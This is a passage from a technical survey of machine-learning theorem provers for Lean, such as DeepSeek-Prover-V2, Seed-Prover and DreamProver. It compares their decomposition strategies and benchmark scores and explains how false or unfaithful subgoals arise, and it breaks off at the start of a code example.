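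Ren and colleagues report that the reward improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems that need several reasoning steps. They publish no comparison with a training run that left the reward out, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The reward plausibly helps because rewarding a proof does little to improve the plan if the proof ignores it. But a prover that finds a mistake in its plan should abandon the plan, and penalizing departures from it discourages that. This may be a reason to use the reward only early in training, though Ren and colleagues don't explain that choice.

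The paper's printed example of reasoning mode also shows how little the requirement can demand. The problem, from the 1992 IMO, is to show that if 1 < p < q < r are integers and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, then (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The model's informal argument shows that the quotient k is at most 3 and goes through the three possible values. Its Lean sketch, however, has these four subgoals:

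- p ≥ 2
- q ≥ 3
- r ≥ 4
- (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) or (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15)

The last one is the theorem's own conclusion. The finished proof contains all four, so it would satisfy the consistency reward, but the first three take only a few lines each. The bound on k and the three cases are inside the proof of the fourth, in nested `have` statements that were not in the sketch. The proof follows the informal argument, but a check limited to the planned `have` statements would not have ensured that.

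To make the 7-billion-parameter model, Ren and colleagues extended the context window of an earlier base model of the same size from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. They trained it on answers that the larger model had written during reinforcement learning, along with direct-mode proofs, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to it.

### The scores of April 2025

The table gives the percentage of miniF2F test problems solved with different numbers of attempts:

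| Model and mode | Tokens per answer | 1 attempt | 32 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, direct | 443 | 55.5 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 4,489 | 58.6 | 75.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 |
| 671 billion, direct | 762 | 59.5 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| 671 billion, reasoning | 6,752 | 61.9 | 82.4 | 86.6 | 88.9 |

The headline result of 88.9%, or 217 of 244 problems, was a record at the time. The best earlier result that Ren and colleagues list is 80.7%, from the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover-Preview with the same number of attempts.

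On the validation half of miniF2F, the models had solved 220 of 244 problems, or 90.2%, by the end of curriculum training. Ren and colleagues then gave the final 671-billion-parameter model 8,192 attempts at each of the remaining 24. It solved two, both from the AIME contest, which brought the total to 91.0%. These scores measure something different from the test score, because the validation problems were used in training and the scores count every problem solved at any point during it, with no fixed number of attempts. Lean users who checked the released proofs found that one from the validation half was invalid, which lowers the total to 221, or 90.6%.

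PutnamBench had 658 Lean problems at the time, and Ren and colleagues ran the 649 that worked with their version of Lean. They reported that the large model solved 49 in reasoning mode with 1,024 attempts per problem. Later papers, including Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Spark-Prover-X1*, and Lin (2026), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, give the figure as 47. That is the better figure to use, since the correction probably came from checks after the release. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, summarized the faults that Lean users had found, and George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, replied that he had received the proofs and was verifying each one. The two invalid Putnam proofs on Rute's list don't explain the difference, because they came from the 7-billion-parameter model and the 49 came from the large one.

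The smaller model's Putnam results are less reliable. Ren and colleagues reported that it solved 23 problems in direct mode, compared with 11 in reasoning mode and 16 for the large model in direct mode. The large model had missed 13 of the 23, so adding them raised the combined total to 62. The paper describes this as a skill the smaller model discovered through reinforcement learning and cites its frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat`, a Lean function for the sizes of sets. According to Rute, this function helped trigger the fault that let invalid proofs through. Those proofs should be rechecked before either the total of 62 or the supposed skill is counted as a result.

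The remaining scores are lower than those on miniF2F. On the test half of ProofNet, a benchmark from undergraduate textbooks, the large model solved 37.1% in reasoning mode and 31.2% in direct mode, with 1,024 attempts per problem. On CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, it solved 12 of the 77 usable ones with 16 attempts per problem. Most of its training data was high-school mathematics, so these benchmarks partly test how well its abilities carry over to other material.

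The large model also solved 59.1% of ProverBench, including 6 of 15 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to 8 of the same 15 without writing formal proofs, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the gap between formal and informal mathematics is narrowing. The comparison is rough because the prover received the correct answer as part of the statement and had 512 attempts to prove it, while DeepSeek-V3 had to find the answer by majority vote over 16 responses. Rute also notes that some ProverBench statements are false, and that others are true only because their hypotheses contradict each other.

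### What produced the gains

On miniF2F, with 32 attempts in reasoning mode, the large model scores 6.8 points higher than the small one. Some of that lead must come from size, but the two models also started from different base models and had different training. Switching the large model from direct to reasoning mode adds 8.6 points, so the choice of mode matters about as much as making the model almost 100 times larger.

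The extra computation used for longer answers can't explain reasoning mode's higher success rate. With 32 attempts per problem, the large model generates about 216,000 tokens in reasoning mode and solves 82.4% of the problems. With 8,192 attempts in direct mode, it generates about 6.2 million tokens and solves 78.3%.

The advantage of reasoning mode also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, the large model scores only 2.4 points higher in reasoning mode, and the uncertainty in each score is about 1.5 points. With 8,192 attempts, it scores 10.6 points higher. Reasoning mode seems to help mainly by letting the model solve more problems over many attempts, and much less by raising the success rate of an average attempt. This may be because different plans suit different problems, but the scores alone don't establish that.

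None of this isolates the effect of decomposition. Unlike in direct mode, the model in reasoning mode thinks at length, writes down lemmas, and has had reinforcement learning on such answers. A model trained to reason without listing lemmas might do just as well. The comparison also can't show whether the curriculum helped, because both modes were trained with subgoals among their practice problems. Ren and colleagues also added other new problems and don't report a run that included those but left out the subgoals.

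The validation result is more direct evidence. During training, the 7-billion-parameter prover and DeepSeek-V3's sketches together solved 90.2% of the validation half, while the released 7-billion-parameter model in direct mode solved 75.0% of the test half with 8,192 attempts. The two halves have the same mix of subjects. Sketches probably account for part of the 15-point gap, as do repeated training on the same problems and an open-ended number of attempts. The paper doesn't separate the 220 solved validation problems into those proved whole and those proved through subgoals, which would at least show how often the prover needed a sketch.

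In hundreds of the cold-start examples, the prover failed on the whole theorem but proved every subgoal, so the method produced training proofs that had not come from whole-theorem attempts. More of those attempts might have solved some of these theorems too, especially if the failed ones used a small budget. The published experiments don't show how much the proofs improved the final model.

The final model solved only 2 of the 24 problems in the validation half that the sketches had left unsolved, despite about 197,000 attempts. It solved 10 of the 20 IMO problems in each half, although the curriculum had targeted only one half. Twenty problems are too few to rule out a benefit from the curriculum, but the results give no sign of a large one at the hardest level.

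Later results show that a smaller model can reach such scores. Lin reports that a 32-billion-parameter prover scored 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and solved 86 Putnam problems with 184 attempts. When progress on human-written problems stalls, *Goedel-Prover-V2* generates more training problems through scaffolded data synthesis. It also trains the model to correct its own proofs. Because so much changed at once, the comparison doesn't show which kind of synthetic problem works best, but it makes size a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek's results.

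### Unproved sketches as training data in Spark-Prover-X1

Zhou and colleagues, at the Chinese company iFlytek, used sketches differently. They had translated a large collection of informal problems into more than 4 million Lean statements, and existing provers had solved about half. For theorems the provers had failed to solve, a language model wrote an informal plan and turned it into a sketch. These sketches became part of the training data for Spark-Prover-X1, a 7-billion-parameter prover.

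In DeepSeek's cold start, every subgoal has a proof. Here none does, and the assembly is missing as well, because each sketch ends with an extra `sorry` in place of the step from the subgoals to the theorem. Lean would therefore accept a sketch like this one:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  have h1 : (a - b)^2 ≥ 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : (b - c)^2 ≥ 0 := by sorry
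  sorry
```

The subgoal `h1` is false whenever a = b, but the file compiles. Lean can catch malformed statements in these sketches, but only the other two checks, whether the strategy is sound and whether the Lean subgoals match the informal plan, address their content.

Some of the original theorems may be false too. Zhou and colleagues describe the unsolved statements as too challenging, but a statement can also remain unsolved because a translation error made it false. Every proof sketch for a false theorem must contain a false subgoal or combine its subgoals in a way that cannot work. The statements passed a syntax check by Lean and a check of their meaning by language models before their sketches entered the training data, but it is unknown how many false ones got through.

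This makes the sketches unsuitable as examples of correct proofs, but they may still teach a model how to plan. Zhou and colleagues used them in continued pre-training, an early stage in which the model learns from a broad mixture of material, and expected them to help with hard problems later. This approach can use theorems that would add nothing to DeepSeek's cold start, but without Lean's guarantee that the plan works.

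The same mixture included proofs, translations between informal and formal mathematics, and exercises in predicting the proof state after a tactic. For these exercises, a language model explained what a tactic would do and predicted the next state. Zhou and colleagues kept only predictions that matched Lean's output, a stricter check than they applied to the sketches. They then used supervised training on verified proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and, in later rounds, Spark-Prover itself. They finished with a single round of reinforcement learning with GRPO on the hardest problems. Spark-Prover could thus learn decomposition from DeepSeek's finished proofs as well as from the unproved sketches.

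With 32 attempts per problem, it averaged 37.0% across eight benchmarks, compared with 35.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It solved 24% of CombiBench, against DeepSeek's 16%, but its 75.0% on miniF2F was below DeepSeek's 75.6% and Goedel's 84.6%.

On PutnamBench, Spark-Prover solved 27 problems with 32 attempts, two more than the 8-billion-parameter Goedel model. That is 4.1% of the 658 problems, although the paper's table gives 4.7%. With 512 attempts it solved 55, more than the 47 that DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model solved with 1,024. This is a strong result for a small model, but Zhou and colleagues report no version trained without the sketches, so the improvement could have come from the other pre-training tasks or from the proofs written by other provers. A lead of two problems is also weak evidence about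 the effect of any of these.

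## Seed-Prover: proposing conjectures and keeping proved lemmas

A sketch commits a prover to one plan. If the plan fails, most of the systems described so far drop its subgoals and write a new sketch. Seed-Prover, which the Chinese company ByteDance presented in July 2025, keeps the lemmas it has proved and reuses them in later attempts. On the hardest problems, it proves thousands of facts about the problem before it has any plan. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu et al., 2025) describes the system and its first competition, the 2025 IMO.

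### Lemmas before the theorem

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 starts with the theorem and states its subgoals inside the proof. Seed-Prover writes its lemmas first, each as a separate statement, and then a theorem that uses them. In this style, the inequality from the first section could become:

```lean
lemma sq_diff (x y : ℝ) : (x - y)^2 ≥ 0 := by
  exact sq_nonneg (x - y)

theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
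  nlinarith [sq_diff a b, sq_diff b c, sq_diff c a]
```

The lemma has its own variables, so the theorem can apply it to three different pairs. One lemma replaces three `have` statements.

The larger benefit of separate lemmas comes when an attempt fails. Lean checks each lemma separately, so if only the last line of this file were wrong, `sq_diff` would still be proved, and the next attempt could start from it. Reusing a correct `have` statement from a rejected theorem means extracting it first, which risks losing a hypothesis. Separate lemmas also show which parts of a failed attempt are proved, which is a better measure of progress than a bare rejection, though the one lemma left may be the hard one.

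Lemmas from different attempts can also be combined. Suppose a theorem follows from lemmas A, B and C. One attempt proves A and C but fails to prove B, while another proves only B. Neither attempt proves the theorem, but their lemmas together may be enough to prove it. Each lemma states all its hypotheses, so it remains valid in any file with the same definitions. However, two attempts are unlikely to choose exactly the same three lemmas, so the model usually still has to work out how to prove the theorem from the lemmas it has.

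For each difficult problem, Seed-Prover keeps a lemma pool that records each lemma's statement, name and full proof, how hard it was to prove, and which other lemmas it depends on. In later attempts, it can search the pool for relevant lemmas or draw the hardest ones.

### Listing properties instead of planning a proof

A model writes a sketch by working backward from the theorem to statements that would imply it. Chen, Gu and colleagues point out that *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* assumes that someone can already solve the problem informally. They added a proposer that works forward. Given the problem, and optionally some lemmas already proved, it lists 10 to 50 properties that might hold, without committing to any approach. Calling it repeatedly produces a longer and more varied list.

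Functional equations are their example, because one can ask whether an unknown function is injective, monotonic or periodic long before knowing how to find it. Problem 2 of the 2017 IMO, which Seed-Prover solved in its most expensive setting, asks for all functions f on the real numbers such that

f(f(x)f(y)) + f(x + y) = f(xy)

for all x and y. The solutions are f(x) = 0, f(x) = x − 1 and f(x) = 1 − x. An invented list of conjectures for this problem could include:

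- f(1) = 0.
- f(x + 1) = f(x) − f(0) for every x.
- f is periodic.
- f is injective, so it never takes the same value twice.
- If f is not zero everywhere, then f is injective.

The first two are true and follow from a few substitutions. The third is false, because x − 1 is a solution and is not periodic. The fourth fails only for the zero function. The last is true and is the main step in a well-known solution, after which little work remains.

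Nothing in the list depends on knowing that solution, but someone has to sort the true statements from the false. Seed-Prover tries to prove each conjecture and also tries to disprove it, which means proving its negation. LooKeng, ByteDance's interface to Lean, can generate the negated statement automatically. For the fourth conjecture, the negation is:

```lean
lemma not_always_injective :
    ¬ ∀ f : ℝ → ℝ,
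      (∀ x y, f (f x * f y) + f (x + y) = f (x * y)) →
      Function.Injective f := by
  sorry
```

The zero function is a counterexample that proves the negation. A proof of the negation shows that the conjecture is false, which failed attempts alone do not, so the prover can stop working on it.

Backward search can produce false subgoals, even when the sketch's assembly correctly derives the theorem from them. Forward search builds a pool of proved lemmas, but these may not be enough to prove the theorem, so it needs many conjectures and a way to pick out the useful ones.

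### Light, medium and heavy search

Seed-Prover has three settings, and it uses the more expensive ones for problems that the cheaper ones leave unsolved.

In the light setting, the model writes a proof and revises it up to 8 to 16 times using Lean's error messages. Some revisions only fix syntax, but others change the whole approach. The model also summarizes its earlier work so that it can continue after reaching the token limit for a single answer. It repeats this process from 8 to 16 separate starts, for a total budget equivalent to 64 to 256 whole proofs, which takes one to two hours. On one problem, the second of the 2022 IMO, revision greatly reduced the budget needed. Seed-Prover proved it in the light setting, but needed a budget of 8,192 attempts to prove it without revisions.

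The medium setting has an outer loop that revises the whole proof and adds an inner loop that works on unproved lemmas. Suppose a draft proof contains lemmas A, B and C, and Lean accepts only A. The outer loop passes B and C to the inner loop, which runs a separate light search for each, with eight starts and up to eight revisions. If the inner loop proves B, the outer loop adds that proof to its prompt and continues, and it may find a way to do without C. Proofs from the medium setting can exceed 1,000 lines.

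Both settings start from an attempt to prove the theorem. The heavy setting starts from the list of properties:

1. The proposer fills a conjecture pool, by default with 5,000 conjectures. The lemma pool is empty.
2. The prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture with a light search.
3. Each proved conjecture moves to the lemma pool, where attempts at the main theorem can use it.
4. The proposer reads proved lemmas and suggests further conjectures.
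5. After days of search, the pool contains several thousand facts. The system removes those that are irrelevant or have very short proofs and ranks the rest.
6. The prover receives a few hundred of the top-ranked lemmas and attempts the theorem in the medium setting.

If each of the 5,000 conjectures used its full light budget, the second step alone would take between 320,000 and 1.28 million proof attempts. Easy conjectures need far fewer, but the total is still large enough to explain why the heavy setting runs for days.

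### Why the hard lemmas matter most

The ranking is based on each lemma's proof rate (how reliably the prover can prove it), the length of its proof, and its relevance to the problem, which a language model judges. Chen, Gu and colleagues found that lemmas with a low proof rate were often the crucial ones.

This is to be expected, because storing a lemma saves more work when the lemma is harder to prove. A lemma with a proof rate of 1/2 takes two attempts on average, so the model could easily prove it again if it were missing from the pool. One with a proof rate of 1/100 takes 100 attempts on average, and storing it saves that work every time a later attempt needs it. In the functional equation, f(1) = 0 is useful but easy to prove. Proving that every nonzero solution is injective takes much more work, and a prover that has this lemma in the pool has finished most of the problem.

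But a low proof rate can also mean that a statement is awkward to handle in Lean. Three of the hardest miniF2F problems that Seed-Prover solved were AMC problems that are fairly easy to solve informally. They were hard because it is laborious in Lean to count the roots of a polynomial or to apply Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots to the coefficients. Ratings of human difficulty are also a poor guide to how hard a problem is for Seed-Prover. A widely used olympiad scale rates problem 6 of the 2003 IMO at 35 and problem 4 of the 2025 IMO at only 15, but Seed-Prover solved the first in its medium setting and needed its heavy setting for the second.

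A lemma that is hard only because of such obstacles can still be worth storing, since proving it again would meet the same obstacles, but an irrelevant lemma is not worth storing however hard it was to prove. The proof rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so selection depends heavily on the relevance score. The finding about proof rates is the developers' observation, and they give no count of how often it held and no test of the ranking without the relevance score.

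### Training a prover to use lemmas it did not write

A prover that receives hundreds of lemmas in its prompt has to pick the few it needs, and training on bare theorem statements gives it no practice at that. ByteDance's researchers therefore varied the prompts at random during reinforcement learning. A prompt could include an informal hint or a full informal proof, similar lemmas, proved lemmas, failed lemmas, earlier attempts at the theorem or summaries of them, and Lean's error messages. The three search settings later put the same kinds of material into the prompt.

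Seed-Prover's reward is the usual 1 for a successful proof and 0 otherwise, with a format penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas before the theorem. The penalty only checks that lemmas are present, unlike DeepSeek's consistency reward, which penalized proofs that omitted subgoals the model had planned. A trivial lemma might pass this check, so the incentive to write useful lemmas has to come from the reward for a successful proof.

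The researchers also adjusted the difficulty of the training problems. When the model could not prove a problem in a single pass, the proposer wrote easier variants, which joined the training set as DeepSeek's subgoals had. The researchers also removed any problem with a proof rate above 1/4. This limit is strict, since a problem that the model proves half the time still provides both successes and failures to learn from, and it concentrates training on proofs that the model finds only occasionally. As training progressed, the researchers raised the difficulty of the problems and the maximum length of the answers.

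### Four problems by the deadline

ByteDance took part in the 2025 IMO by official invitation. Human experts translated the problems into Lean. For problems that ask for a value, a general-purpose model suggested the answer before the experts translated them. The deadline for proofs was July 18.

A separate program, Seed-Geometry, solved the geometry problem in two seconds once it had a human-written formulation. Seed-Prover solved problem 5 in the medium setting within a day. Problems 3 and 4 took three days each in the heavy setting, and their proofs were 2,000 and 4,000 lines long. ByteDance's AI research team announced that the IMO had certified a score of 30 out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal (ByteDance Seed, 2025). Two of those points were partial credit for problem 1. Seed-Prover found the right construction during the contest but needed four more days of search to complete the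 proof. It did not solve problem 6.

The paper's headline result of five problems out of six thus includes one solved too late to count. *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on a rival prover, also counts that problem when it credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal performance. Like Seed-Prover, Aristotle splits problems into lemmas and uses the solved ones as context for later reasoning, but it builds each proof step by step with a tree search. Its own gold-medal-level result suggests that using lemmas does not depend on writing whole proofs.

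Seed-Prover proved 121 of 155 earlier IMO problems. It solved 72 of the 85 algebra problems but only 7 of the 14 combinatorics problems. On CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, it proved 30 of 100 problems. Combinatorics problems often introduce new definitions, and a prover has to prove basic facts about them before it can work on the problem itself.

### Seed-Prover 1.5: one lemma at a time

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) presents a version that uses Lean more often. The new prover submits one lemma at a time, whereas the original wrote a complete file before Lean checked any of it. If Lean accepts a lemma, the system stores it, and the model can use it without writing it out again. This leaves more of the limited context for the rest of the proof.

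The model decides when to call its tools. Besides checking lemmas, it can search Mathlib for theorems and run Python programs, for instance to test a conjecture on small numbers. One attempt can use up to 64,000 tokens and 28 tool calls. If the model reaches a limit, it can summarize what it has learned and start again from the summary.

Training began with supervised examples of tool use, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. To select problems, the researchers ran the supervised model on each one, with four attempts of up to eight rounds. They removed problems it proved more than three times and those it could not prove with any kind of prompt. If the model succeeded only when given a summary of earlier failures, they kept the problem and trained the model to solve it without the summary.

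Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000 and from 15 tool calls to 10. The success rate may have risen partly because the model trained on the same problems repeatedly, but accuracy also rose on 200 PutnamBench problems that the researchers used for monitoring.

### Splitting again when a lemma resists

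For harder theorems, Seed-Prover 1.5 combines three models. The first writes an informal proof divided into lemmas, the second, the sketch model, turns that proof into a Lean sketch with separately stated lemmas, and the third is the prover just described. The sketch model's training reward combines Lean's check of the sketch with language models' judgments of the lemmas.

One of the published sketches is for a 1999 Putnam problem, to show that a polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. The sketch has five lemmas:

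- If p is zero, the theorem holds.
- If p is not zero, then p = h²q for some polynomials h and q, with q positive everywhere.
- A polynomial that is positive everywhere is a sum of two squares.
- If p = h²q and q is a sum of two squares, then so is p.
- A sum of two squares has the form that the theorem requires.

The first and the last two are routine. The prover works on each lemma with a small budget of three attempts with up to three rounds each, and it may either prove or disprove the lemma. What happens next depends on the outcome:

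- If it proves the lemma, that part is finished.
- If it disproves the lemma, the sketch goes back to the sketch model for revision.
- If it does neither, the lemma gets an informal proof and a sketch of its own.

If the prover failed to prove the third lemma, for example, a new sketch could factor q into quadratics, each a sum of two squares, and then show that a product of such sums is also a sum of two squares.

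The search goes at most four levels deep. For PutnamBench, the system retried the theorems it had not proved within four levels. It put the lemmas it had proved into the context and restarted from the original theorem, for up to eight levels in total. The original Seed-Prover also reused proved lemmas from failed searches.

This workflow starts from a complete informal proof, as *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* did. The heavy setting was unusual because its proposer let Seed-Prover work without one. The researchers made the change because language models had become much better at informal proofs in the meantime. When a model can already solve the problem in words, a sketch takes far less compute than thousands of exploratory conjectures. Forward search has more to offer on problems that no available model can solve informally, but the published results for version 1.5 don't test it on such problems.

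### Faster results with parallel search

The later system solved the same five IMO problems within 16.5 hours:

| IMO 2025 problem | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four days after the contest search | 16.5 hours |
| 2 (geometry program) | 2 seconds | under a minute |
| 3 | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 4 | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 5 | within 1 day | 1 hour |
| 6 | unsolved | unsolved |

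The compute budget was 20 H20-days per problem, where an H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for a day. The original system used 18 in its medium setting. *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), ByteDance Seed's announcement of the new version, equates the five solutions with 35 points, enough for gold by earlier IMO standards, but the test took place after the competition.

Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, all except A5. Problems A2 and B3 took half an hour each, and B1 took the full nine hours. The compute limit was 40 H20-days per problem, and using all of it in nine hours would require about 107 chips running at once. The short times therefore depend on parallel search as well as on a better prover.

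The researchers say that the training data could not have included material from either contest. This is easier to accept for the Putnam, which took place the same month the paper appeared. By then, the IMO problems and ByteDance's own proofs had been public for five months.

On the larger benchmarks, the full system solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems, 80 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems in FATE-H, and 33 of 100 in FATE-X, which is at the level of PhD qualifying exams or above. It also proved 15 statements from a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Seed-Prover 1.5* describes these as relatively simple and leaves out others that a faulty translation had made trivial.

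### Lemmas that outlast the problem

Seed-Prover starts each problem with an empty lemma pool. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) carries lemmas over to new problems. LEGO-Prover had earlier tried this with a growing library, but a later analysis found no clear evidence that its lemmas were reused or that the library helped when computing budgets were equal. Lemmas written for one theorem are often too specific to use in proving another.

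DreamProver therefore rewrites its lemmas in a more general form. It alternates between two stages, named after the wake-sleep algorithm for training neural networks. In the wake stage, a general-purpose model tries to prove about 100 training theorems on one subject, using any lemmas in the library, which starts out empty. If a direct proof fails, the model writes a sketch and turns the gaps into separate theorems, splitting up to three levels deep. The theorems it proves directly are the input to the sleep stage.

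In the sleep stage, a model describes each of these theorems in words, and a program groups those with similar descriptions. For each group, the model proposes more general lemmas that could help prove the theorems in it. The system discards candidates whose formulas aren't similar in structure to any theorem in the group, discards near-duplicates of lemmas already in the library, and tries to prove the rest. When the library is full, the system removes the least-used lemmas. After five cycles, each subject has fewer than 100 lemmas, few enough to fit into a single prompt.

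The inequality library contains classic results such as the Schur and Nesbitt inequalities. The number theory library includes facts already in Mathlib, such as Euclid's lemma and the infinitude of primes. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model relevant known facts in a convenient form.

These lemmas differ from the ones Seed-Prover ranks highest. Zhang and colleagues note that their lemmas are relatively easy to prove. A lemma is worth storing within one problem if it was hard to prove, but even an easy lemma can be worth keeping if enough proofs across many problems use it.

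Zhang and colleagues compared DreamProver with Hilbert, the recursive system described earlier, on problems from outside the training sets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the general-purpose model in both, the numbers of solved problems were:

| Subject | Problems | Hilbert | DreamProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 154 | 95 | 110 |
| Number theory | 106 | 24 | 44 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 17 | 27 |

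The reported average improvement of 61% is the mean of the relative gains in three subjects: 20%, 114% and 50%, each averaged over three general-purpose models. Number theory raises this average because Hilbert solved so few of those problems. If all 303 problems count equally, the gain is between 33% and 47%, depending on the model, or about 15 to 17 percentage points. Hilbert used only two levels of splitting here, instead of its usual five, to control the cost.

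On the 154 inequality problems, DreamProver with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 104 with its lemma library and 55 without it. With one cycle instead of five, it solved 76, and with one cycle and no grouping, it solved 53. A large collection of specific lemmas therefore did not help until they were generalized. The baseline of 55 is low, though. The same model solved 56 by writing 32 whole proofs per problem, and Hilbert solved 89 with it. The library's advantage is therefore 15 problems when measured against Hilbert, compared with 49 when measured against DreamProver without the library.

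On average, 58% of the lemmas in a library appeared in at least one proof of a test problem, and 71% of the proved theorems used at least one library lemma. DreamProver also generated 48% fewer tokens per test problem than Hilbert, not counting the tokens used to build the libraries from 100 training problems per subject. Including those tokens brings the total for these 303 test problems to almost exactly Hilbert's, so a library saves computation only when it is used for more problems than this.

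## False subgoals and subgoals that misstate the informal proof

Here is another sketch of the inequality from the first section:

```lean
theorem sum_sq (a b c : ℝ) :
    a^2 + b^2 + c^2 ≥ a*b + b*c + c*a := by
  have h1 : a^2 ≥ a*b := by sorry
  have h2 : b^2 ≥ b*c := by sorry
  have h3 : c^2 ≥ c*a := by sorry
  linarith
```

The three subgoals add up to the theorem, so `linarith` closes the goal and Lean accepts the file with its usual warning about `sorry`. But all three subgoals are false. With a = 1 and b = 2, the first would require 1 ≥ 2, and the others fail for the same pair of values. A prover therefore cannot complete this proof with any amount of computation, even though the theorem is true.

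For positive numbers, the three subgoals amount to a ≥ b, b ≥ c and c ≥ a, so they all hold only when the numbers are equal. Someone who assumes a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ 0 can easily miss this, because the first two subgoals follow from the assumption and only the third reverses the assumed order.

When a proof sketch compiles, Lean has checked that the subgoals imply the theorem, but not that the subgoals are true. Stronger subgoals make the implication easier to prove, and a false subgoal such as 0 = 1 implies any theorem. Keeping only sketches that compile therefore does not protect a system against subgoals that claim too much.

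### Too strong, too weak or just different

A subgoal can also be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates the informal step it was supposed to express. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating reasoning steps into Lean, applies faithfulness to invalid steps as well as valid ones. A faithful translation of a wrong step is a false statement, and a subgoal can also be true without being faithful.

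Suppose the informal step is "if x > 1, then x² > 1", where x is a real number. A model might write any of these:

| Formal subgoal | Compared with the informal step | True? |
|---|---|---|
| if x > 1, then x² > 1 | the same | yes |
| if x > 1, then x² > x | stronger | yes |
| x² > 1 | stronger | no (x = 0) |
| if x > 1, then x² > 0 | weaker | yes |
| if x² > 1, then x > 1 | the converse | no (x = −2) |

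The claim x² > x is unfaithful but useful, because it implies everything the informal step did. The claim x² > 0 is too weak, and this usually causes an error in Lean, because an assembly that needs x² > 1 no longer compiles. The false claim that x² > 1 for every x causes no such error, because the assembly still works.

Catching the errors that Lean misses requires comparing the Lean statement with the informal step. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model with a checklist to do this. The model scores whether the Lean statement makes the same step in the argument, concerns the same objects, preserves the direction of implications and the order of quantifiers, and keeps assumptions and conclusions in their original roles. The statement passes only if its total score and its scores on the critical items all exceed a threshold. The converse in the table would fail the check on the direction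 of implications.

*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often the meaning changes when a system translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, the system had corrected a student's error. For example, one student left out a transpose and multiplied matrices of incompatible dimensions. Lean rejects such a product as a type error, so the system revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the mistake. In other cases, the student's step was vague and the Lean version was stronger than what the student meant, though students could sometimes use the stronger statement to make progress.

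Students wrote these steps, so the percentages don't carry over to subgoals written by a prover. But the same mechanism applies, since provers also revise their statements until Lean accepts them. A silent correction helps when the aim is to prove the theorem, as with the repaired sketches in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. It does harm when the informal and formal versions become a training pair, because the model then learns to write correct code that is unrelated to the incorrect prose before it.

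A formal proof can depart from the informal one even when its list of subgoals is faithful. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) calls a formal proof faithful if it reaches its conclusion in the way the informal argument does, and notes that earlier evaluations relied on coarse substitutes such as a model's opinion. *ProofFlow* (2025) shows a Lean proof in which a single `linarith` covers three steps of the original. It also points out that a `have` statement can use everything above it, including facts the informal step never used. *ProofFlow* therefore turns each step into a lemma with only the premises that step depends on. This kind of faithfulness matters when a system is meant to translate a given proof rather than just prove the theorem.

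### Where false subgoals come from

Some subgoals are false because the plan is wrong. In the Putnam attempt mentioned earlier, in which an inequality fails at y = 0.5, the model had to show that x(π − x)/π ≤ sin x for x between 0 and π. It knew that sin y ≥ 2y/π for y up to π/2, and it tried to fit this straight line between the parabola and the sine:

```lean
lemma quad_le (y : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 ≤ y) (h₁ : y ≤ Real.pi / 2) :
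    1 / Real.pi * y * (Real.pi - y) ≤ 2 / Real.pi * y := by sorry
```

For positive y, the claim reduces to π − y ≤ 2, which holds only when y is at least π − 2, or about 1.14. It fails at y = 0.5, where the left side is about 0.421 and the right side about 0.318. The inequality the model was trying to prove is true, but the line does not lie between the two curves, so the proof needs a different bound on the sine.

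A single wrong number can do the same. *ProofCompass* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) prints a model's sketch for the theorem that x⁵ never equals y² + 4 for integers x and y. The sketch compares remainders on division by 11. Its first lemma states that x⁵ leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 11, but 11 is not a possible remainder, and 2⁵ = 32 leaves 10. The rest of the sketch works equally well with the wrong number, since y² + 4 can leave neither 10 nor 11. The error may only be a misprint, because the paper also reports how many attempts the prover needed with lemmas in this style.

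Dropped hypotheses are another cause. An earlier section showed how extraction can lose a condition from the proof state. Conditions that hold only within one case of an argument are especially easy to lose:

```lean
lemma abs_bad (x : ℝ) : |x| = x := by sorry
lemma abs_good (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x) : |x| = x := abs_of_nonneg h
```

A `have` statement for |x| = x is true inside the case x ≥ 0, but as a lemma without that condition it fails at x = −1. Under the *ProofCompass* prompt for selecting lemmas, a claim that depends on a case assumption counts as incorrect on its own, but an implication that includes the assumption may be correct.

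The remaining causes come from Lean's conventions. Many of its functions return a value even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Lean users call these results junk values, and they make all four of these lemmas false:

```lean
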